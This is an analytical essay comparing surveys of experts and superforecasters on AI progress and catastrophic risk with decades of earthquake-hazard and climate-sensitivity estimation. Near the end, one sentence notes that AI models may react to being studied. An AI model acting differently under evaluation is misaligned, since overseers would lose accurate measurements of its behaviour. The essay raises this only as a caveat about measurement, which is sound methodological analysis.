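In those first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though the superforecasters expected slightly less progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists didn't differ systematically from one another. The surveys were mainly about capabilities and adoption, and experts and superforecasters had already been fairly close on capabilities in the 2022 tournament, so their agreement is less of a change than it seems.

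### The one question asked twice

By the summer of 2026, the institute had reported results from only one repeated question, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists answered it in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. They rated the impact on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks technologies from 1 to 10. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is one of the epoch, such as the rise of humans.

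Each person divides 100% probability among the levels, and their expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. Someone who gives levels 8 and 9 a 50% chance each has an expected level of 8.5. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times.

| Average expected level | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
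| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap between experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |
| Gap between experts and public | 0.68 | 0.81 | +0.13 |

Experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates, and the gap between their average estimates shrank by about half. Both groups' estimates also moved further from the public's. The comparison includes only people who answered both times, so new recruits can't explain the changes. However, it leaves out more than a fifth of the original panel.

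The two rises are probably real, but the narrowing of the gap may be due to chance. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their expected level by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% changed it by one level or less. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels. If about 50 of the 264 were superforecasters, each group's rise is about three times its standard error. But the gap's fall of 0.19 levels is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and chance would produce a change at least that large about one time in six.

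None of these figures shows whether individuals came to agree more. If two people who answered 7.5 and 9 swap positions, each moves by more than one level, but the spread is unchanged. They could instead both move to 8.25, in which case they now agree even though neither moved by a full level. The institute's summary doesn't report the spread of individual answers in the two surveys.

The results include one hint of agreement. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. It is now also the most common choice among superforecasters, at 43%, replacing "technology of the decade", which had led with 38%. However, two people can agree on the most likely level and still give very different probabilities to level 10, which would include most of the outcomes that worry concerned experts.

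The superforecasters also now expect faster AI progress than the experts do, after previously expecting slower progress. Their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, is 2047, three years before the experts'. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expect it by 2030 and the public by 2037.

### Impact and risk are different forecasts

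An impact rated high on the scale can be good or bad. One person might choose level 10 because they expect AI to end most diseases, and another because they expect it to end humanity. The superforecasters had raised their impact forecast the most, and they were also the most optimistic. In the spring of 2026, 70% of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of the experts and 42% of the public.

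The tenth survey was about benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the median expert predicted that American life expectancy would reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 was 500,000 after rapid progress and 1.65 million after slow progress. A panelist who becomes more confident that progress will be rapid could therefore raise their forecasts of both benefit and catastrophe.

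### The risk survey of mid-2026

The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered risk directly. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

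The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert's forecasts for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It gives these forecasts under two of its scenarios for AI progress by 2030.

| AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid ÷ slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

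The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if progress was rapid, and about 30% if it was slow.

The written summary gives these medians only for experts and omits interquartile ranges, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters still think a catastrophe is much less likely than experts do, as they did in 2022. Their 70% estimate for the smaller event doesn't settle this, because some panelists expected early disasters to lead to protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. These panelists could consider a moderate disaster likely and an enormous one very unlikely, perhaps partly because the moderate one would prompt those laws.

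Government action is also hard to define in a forecast. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released, but a panelist who doubts that governments can act quickly might still have learned something from it.

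### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

We need the probability of each scenario to turn the conditional forecasts into a total risk, and LEAP's first survey seemed to provide these probabilities. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, with a moderate scenario in between.

However, the panelists had predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match to the world, not how probable each scenario was. A panelist could answer 23% because they saw a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone would agree on it. Another, sure that progress would be moderate, could give the same answer because they expected about a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Similarly, a candidate whose expected vote share is 55%, with a standard error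 of 3 points, has about a 95% chance of winning a two-way race.

According to updates on the Forecasting Research Institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, the blogger titotal analysed the error in detail and raised it with the institute. In December 2025 the institute corrected both the post and the paper, which now describe the 23% as a predicted share of panelists. The correction was right, because the answers can't be converted into probabilities without knowing how much each panelist expected the others to agree. The original question did have a practical advantage, since researchers can score the forecasts against a future vote.

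Another criticism was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. Besides doing many day-long programming jobs, AI in that scenario can arrange a family holiday and control household robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less had no slower scenario to choose. One of the report's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that panelists only had to pick the closest of the three scenarios, so the slow one also covered slower progress. The author added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

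Events have weakened the criticism for intellectual work. In the slow scenario, AI also rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and by autumn 2026 AI had passed that point in mathematics. The criticism is still reasonable for robots, and it also shows the drawback of asking about many abilities at once, because a panelist who expects superhuman mathematics and clumsy robots has no obvious scenario to choose.

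### Have experts become less worried since 2022?

The 2022 tournament used the same threshold for catastrophe. Its AI specialists gave a median probability of 12% that AI would cause one by 2100, and its superforecasters gave about 2%. If we treat the vote shares from LEAP's first survey as probabilities, and assume that the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the LEAP experts' estimate of the overall risk is between about 4% and 8%. The vote shares may be poor probabilities, but any other probabilities would still give an overall risk between 2% and 10%. This is only a rough calculation from group medians, but it puts the LEAP experts' estimate below that of the 2022 specialists and probably above that of the superforecasters.

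The figure is most likely lower because LEAP recruited different experts. In the 2022 tournament, at most 32 people answered as AI specialists, and the experts had unusually strong ties to effective altruism. LEAP has about ten times as many experts, and many are economists or policy specialists who don't study catastrophic risk.

The definitions probably matter less. The institute describes the 2026 event both as "AI-related" and as "directly caused by AI". Some panelists may have read "AI-related" broadly, but that would raise their estimates, so it can't explain a fall.

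Until the institute repeats the catastrophe questions with the same panel, we can't tell whether its members have become more or less worried. LEAP's only evidence about the same people over time is that they now expect AI to have a larger impact. If experts did become less worried, that would need explaining, because AI improved faster than most of them had expected. One possible explanation is that they were reassured by how companies and governments responded.

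### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A second large panel gave much more alarming figures. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from around the world to rate 24 risks from AI (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They ran three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again.

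The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as usual. With practical safety measures, they still put the chance above 10% for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power, and above 5% for all 24 risks.

According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts saw a one in five chance that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do enough harm to kill millions of people. But the study's definition of catastrophe is much broader, covering more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. A cyberattack that killed nobody would count if it caused more than $100 billion in losses.

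This makes the Delphi catastrophe closer to LEAP's smaller harm event, which has the same financial threshold. The median LEAP expert gave that event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, not far from the one in five that Axios reported.

The resemblance is misleading, however, because LEAP's 16% covers AI-driven disasters of every kind, while the Delphi figure covers only one of 24 risks. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The total implied by the Delphi answers is lower because the risks clearly overlap, since the same cyberattack could count under several headings. But that total is still hard to reconcile with 16% unless the risks overlap almost completely or much of it comes from intangible harms. People shown a long list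 of risks may also give each one a sizeable probability without checking what their answers add up to.

The headline figures describe the panel as a whole, so they can't show how much individual members changed their estimates between rounds. Even if the estimates moved closer together, the experts would have been responding to one another's opinions rather than to new test results.

### Surveys of AI researchers

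LEAP and the Delphi study chose their experts partly for their prominence or their interest in AI's effects. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI instead targets researchers who publish at the field's main conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds so far, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round reached 2,778 researchers, about four times as many as the year before, partly because it covered six publication venues instead of two. Comparing rounds therefore mixes changes of opinion with changes in who answered.

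In a 2023 survey, 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median estimate was 5% and their average was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When the organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the average was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are clearly not typical of AI researchers.

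Wording can matter even more than selection. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that for researchers surveyed in 2023, the median date for AI able to do most human professions as well as a typical person was more than 69 years earlier than their date for the full automation of labour. The two events aren't identical, but few people would expect decades between them. If two surveys word a question slightly differently, their results could therefore suggest a large change in expert opinion even when there was none.

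*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers who answered a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That is a view about policy rather than a risk estimate. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% might want to slow down because the loss would be so great, while someone who puts it at 20% might oppose a slowdown because they expect a less careful country to take the lead.

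### How the capability forecasts turned out

The panels' capability forecasts are much easier to check. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results in October. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

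| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Median LEAP expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the group averages | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | An apparent solution in September 2026 |

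When Todd wrote, nobody had formally validated the September result in the last row, but Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The researchers in that survey specialized in the technology, yet they were wrong by nearly three decades. Todd had given the same kind of result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts did better. They gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but few of them can have expected it within about a year.

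Todd's scoring is informal and biased towards its conclusion, because by October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. Todd's own forecast that leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by December may turn out to be too high. The largest misses are also in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and AI has improved fastest. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Progress has still been slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, at about three quarters of its pace by Lifland and Kokotajlo's later estimate.

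Even so, the forecasters mostly underestimated capabilities, which fits the results of LEAP's repeated question. Superforecasters had underestimated progress more than experts had, and they later raised their impact forecasts by about twice as much, as we would usually expect from people who were more surprised by the same evidence.

The effect on their risk estimates should be smaller. Suppose a panelist, like the median expert, puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. If they double the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, their total risk estimate rises from 3.6% to 5.2%, an increase of less than half. A sceptic who puts the same two risks at 0.2% and 0.1% and makes the same update would go from 0.12% to 0.14%. The ratio between their estimates would grow from 30 to 37, even though both learned the same thing about AI.

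One of the risk survey's forecasts can soon be checked. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion and $70 billion, respectively.

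## What earthquake and climate risk show about better measurement

Researchers have rarely asked the same people the same AI forecasting question twice, and never over more than a few years. Earthquake and climate scientists have been estimating uncertain risks for decades, so their experience is a better guide to when new data reduce disagreement among experts.

### Two hazard estimates for the same nuclear plants

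In the 1980s, two American programmes estimated how likely earthquakes were to shake nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid for one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and a group of power companies paid for the other at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). Large earthquakes are rare in the region, so both relied heavily on the judgement of earth scientists.

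The programmes ranked the plants in roughly the same order of danger, but Livermore's mean estimates were consistently higher. A 1997 review by the National Research Council describes the differences between the means as "orders of magnitude". The medians were much closer. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), they generally differed by less than a factor of 2, and the department used 1.2 as a typical figure.

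The means were further apart because Livermore's experts were far less certain. The U.S. Department of Energy compared each study's 85th percentile with its median for shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity (0.2g). If the logarithm of the hazard follows a bell curve, this ratio, r, also determines how far the mean lies above the median:

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(r) / 1.04

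| Study | 85th percentile ÷ median | Implied mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Livermore, without one outlying expert | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Livermore, all experts | 11.2 | 15 |

The means would therefore differ by a factor of about 9, even though the medians differ by a factor of only 1.2. This calculation assumes a bell curve, but it shows how two groups with similar medians can report very different means.

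The Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina was an extreme case. Livermore had 2,750 curves for the site, each giving the yearly chance of different strengths of shaking under one set of assumptions. The highest 21 curves, less than 1% of the total, accounted for about half the mean, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The highest curve alone accounted for 13% of the mean. That curve is hard to believe because it implied a 1 in 7.6 chance each year of shaking above 0.25g, or about 39 such events in the region's 300 years of historical records.

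Averages of AI risk estimates can be just as lopsided. If a panel gave equal weight to the 2023 medians of 20% and 0.12%, the higher figure would account for more than 99% of the average.

### The outlying expert

Five experts gave Livermore models of how strongly the ground shakes at different distances from an earthquake. The fifth expert had based his partly on Californian data, which may not apply in the east. Measurements from a 1988 earthquake at Saguenay in Quebec generally contradicted his model, and a consulting firm recommended leaving him out. But no single model fitted the Saguenay data at every distance, so the data gave reason to doubt the other models too.

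The fifth expert, whose input had made Livermore's mean estimates much higher, later changed his model. Even without his input, the ratio of the 85th percentile to the median was about twice as large in Livermore's study as in EPRI's. The U.S. Department of Energy concluded that the studies' inputs were otherwise very similar, and that the main problem was how the experts had assessed their uncertainty.

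### Asking the Livermore experts again

In 1992 and 1993, Livermore went back to its experts with different questions. Sobel, in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, explains that the original questionnaires had asked for the two constants in a standard formula for how often earthquakes occur:

log N = a − b × m

Here N is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m, and the logarithm is base 10. Experts gave separate uncertainties for a and b, which led to implausibly wide ranges for large earthquakes. Suppose an expert thinks b could be 0.2 higher or lower. If a is held fixed, the rate at magnitude 7 could be 25 times higher or lower. But if the expert first fixes the rate at magnitude 3.75, where there are many more earthquakes to count, the same uncertainty about b makes the rate at magnitude 7 at most 4.5 times higher or lower.

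In the new interviews, Livermore therefore asked directly how many earthquakes to expect at two magnitudes, and checked the answers against historical records. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainty fell sharply. These changes, together with revised ground-motion estimates, cut Livermore's estimate of the mean hazard at 0.2g by a factor of 5 to 30 and brought it much closer to EPRI's.

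This is strong evidence that the way researchers ask for estimates can create a large disagreement. It wasn't a clean experiment, though, because Livermore also gave the experts newer research on ground motion. It also told them what had been wrong with their earlier answers, so some may have narrowed their ranges because they knew they were expected to.

An earlier Livermore study had attributed the disagreement to technical choices, such as different ground-motion models. The National Research Council objected that this didn't explain why competent scientists with similar data had made such different choices.

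### Representing disagreement without forcing consensus

The two programmes' sponsors and the Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee to recommend a better method. In its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the committee concluded that differences between such studies come mainly from procedure rather than earth science. It also acknowledged that nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation for the gap between Livermore and EPRI.

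The committee distinguished four kinds of consensus. Experts might all accept the same value or the same probability distribution. They might instead agree that a combined distribution represents their panel, or that it represents the whole informed scientific community. The committee aimed for the last kind, because people who disagree about the science can often still agree on the range of defensible views.

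For the most difficult questions, a small team leads a panel through several workshops. Outside specialists argue for particular models, while panel members evaluate all the models, including their own. Each member must be able to explain an opponent's reasoning to that opponent's satisfaction. Members first give their own estimates, then estimate the distribution of views in the wider community. The leaders combine the answers and take responsibility for the result. Independent reviewers follow the work from the start. This process, like the IDEA procedure used for cyberattacks, can succeed even if the experts never agree.

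The committee also let panel leaders give less weight to an outlier's view. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) describes an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a weight of 20%. If the panel agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would accept it, the leaders can give it a weight of 1% instead.

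If four experts put a yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 10, the average with equal weights is about 2%. Giving the fifth expert a weight of 1% lowers the average to 0.11%, which is still 11 times the other four experts' estimate.

This rule wouldn't settle the dispute about AI. The committee defined an outlier as someone whose estimate is far from the others' and who can't support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. Sceptical and concerned forecasters each have many informed supporters, so neither side fits the definition. The leaders would also have to decide who belongs to the informed community, and AI safety researchers would produce a very different distribution than economists would.

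The National Research Council praised the procedure but wasn't sure that experts can judge what their whole community thinks. The 2022 tournament on existential risk gives some reason for that doubt, because strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts.

The estimates still changed after the programmes agreed. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 199* reports that preliminary work by the US Geological Survey in 2004 suggested that the yearly chance of shaking beyond design level, given as a reference figure for 29 plants, had risen from 1 in 100,000 to 6 or 7 in 100,000. New ground-motion models were the main reason. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reported that EPRI and the two government agencies released a joint model of the region's earthquake sources in 2012, after four years of work,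 to replace the models of the 1980s.

### Four decades of estimating climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is how much the average global temperature would eventually rise if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The main published ranges for it, including those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), changed little for more than three decades.

| Year | Assessment | Range | Stated probability |
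|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Committee led by Jule Charney | 1.5–4.5°C | None |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2–4.5°C | At least 66% |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C | At least 66% |
| 2020 | Sherwood and colleagues | 2.6–3.9°C | 66% |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4°C | At least 66% |

These ranges describe how uncertain a group was when it wrote a joint assessment, so a narrower range doesn't prove that individual scientists came to agree. Interviews with individual experts provide more direct evidence of whether they agree. In 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith published the answers of 16 leading American climate scientists. Most gave wide, overlapping ranges for climate sensitivity, but one gave a far lower estimate with much more confidence.

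In 2010, Kirsten Zickfeld, Morgan, Keith and another colleague published interviews with 14 leading climate scientists. Given the same moderate path of future heating, the scientists' median forecasts of warming between 2000 and 2050 ran from 0.8°C to 1.8°C, and some of their interquartile ranges didn't overlap. Ten of the 14 gave more than a 17% chance that climate sensitivity was above 4.5°C, a higher chance than the IPCC's range implied. The two panels weren't the same, so the interviews can't show how anyone's opinion changed, but they do show that experts still disagreed widely after 15 more years of research.

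### Why better thermometers weren't enough

A simple way to estimate climate sensitivity from past warming is

sensitivity = F × ΔT / (ΔF − ΔN)

F is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre. ΔT is the warming so far, ΔF is the extra heating that caused it, and ΔN is the part of that heating that the planet, mainly its oceans, is still absorbing. ΔF is hard to estimate because air pollution reflects sunlight and has offset an uncertain amount of the heating.

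Suppose the planet has warmed by 1°C and ΔN is 0.6. If ΔF is 2.6, the sensitivity is 2°C. If pollution has offset more of the heating and ΔF is only 1.4, the sensitivity is 5°C. Both sensitivities fit the same temperature record, so measuring the temperature more precisely wouldn't show which is right.

Researchers made progress by combining this record with other evidence. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) used three main kinds of evidence: the physical processes that amplify or reduce warming, the historical temperature record, and climates of the distant past. A sensitivity below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three. The amount of cooling in the last ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5°C.

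The evidence narrowed the range because the three kinds agreed and were largely independent. If n estimates each have a standard deviation of s, and every pair of errors has a correlation of c, the standard deviation of their average is

s × √((1 + (n − 1) × c) / n)

Combining three independent estimates reduces the uncertainty by 42%, but by only 18% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Nine AI benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it by less than 5%. So a fourth kind of evidence may be worth more than many more tests of the same kind.

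To check whether their result depended too heavily on any one assumption, Sherwood and colleagues used different priors, allowed for links between the kinds of evidence, and considered the effect of dismissing one kind entirely. The 66% range stayed within 2.3°C to 4.5°C in their robustness tests. They also used a single definition of sensitivity throughout, since earlier studies had sometimes seemed to disagree only because they defined it differently.

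### When learning widened the range

New knowledge doesn't always reduce uncertainty. The IPCC lowered the bottom of its range for climate sensitivity in 2013, after a period of slow surface warming had led several studies to produce low estimates. Later work with climate models showed that warming in the twentieth century could have been fairly weak even if sensitivity was high, so the historical record was less useful for ruling out high values than scientists had thought.

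Better models can also produce a wider range of estimates. The generation of climate models used for the IPCC's 2013 report gave climate sensitivities between 2.1°C and 4.7°C, and the next generation ran from 1.8°C to 5.6°C. The IPCC could still narrow its own range in 2021 because it relied on several kinds of evidence rather than on the spread of the models. Similarly, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues reported in 2019 that experts had become less certain about how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level, even though observations had improved since 2013, mainly because they were unsure how quickly ice can flow into the ocean.

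The experts' earlier ranges may have been too narrow. If so, widening them after new research was an improvement, even though it looked like a setback. AI experts who become less certain after a surprising test could likewise be improving their forecasts.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Four conditions helped to narrow the earthquake and climate estimates, and AI risk meets them only in part.

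| Condition | Earthquakes and climate | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| A shared model of causes | Experts used the same basic equations and disagreed about the inputs | Partly met for cyberattacks and epidemics, but not for loss of control |
| Repeated observations | Small earthquakes are common, and temperature records are long | Met for capabilities, but not for catastrophes |
| Independent evidence | Several kinds, especially for climate | Weak, because many benchmarks measure similar skills |
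| An agreed procedure | Earthquake specialists adopted one after 1997, and the IPCC has its own | Several exist, but none is standard |

The lack of a shared model may matter most. In the 2010 interviews, all 14 climate scientists named clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future warming, so research on clouds was relevant to all of them. The sceptical and concerned forecasters of 2023 didn't agree on any comparable question about AI.

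Independent evidence should be easier to obtain. Controlled trials with human volunteers, records of AI incidents and crime statistics have different weaknesses from benchmarks and from one another. But even if their results were all consistent, they would mostly be evidence about misuse and small accidents.

Procedure is probably the easiest condition to meet. The Livermore experience suggests asking experts to estimate the same AI risk in two formats, since wording made an enormous difference when the 2022 tournament's organisers surveyed the public. But this is unlikely to close the gap between the sceptical and concerned groups of 2023, because their medians were more than 100 times apart, whereas Livermore and EPRI had similar medians and very different means.

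### How AI differs from earthquakes and the climate

Earthquake scientists can learn about large events from small ones because the same formula roughly describes both. Nobody knows whether AI accidents follow a similar rule. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of accident frequency fell by a fixed amount for each tenfold rise in deaths. If forecasters extrapolated from accidents that kill 50 people to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, an error of only 0.2 in that fixed amount would change their estimate of the catastrophe's frequency by a factor of nearly 30. The largest catastrophes might also have causes that nobody could discover by studying small accidents.

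AI systems also change while researchers are measuring them. Climate sensitivity is nearly constant over a human lifetime, so measurements from 1980 are still useful. If the length of tasks that leading AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold during a year-long study. The theorems that predict eventual agreement assume that everyone is observing the same process, which may not be true of tests on successive AI models.

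Unlike earthquakes, AI models may also react to being studied, and developers can train them to do well on a published benchmark without making them equally good at the work it represents.

Finally, climate sensitivity leaves out human choices. Scientists estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause, and others forecast how much people will emit. Most AI risk estimates combine how the technology will behave with how companies, governments and criminals will respond. Forecasters could separate the two by making conditional forecasts that specify both the AI capability and the safeguards.
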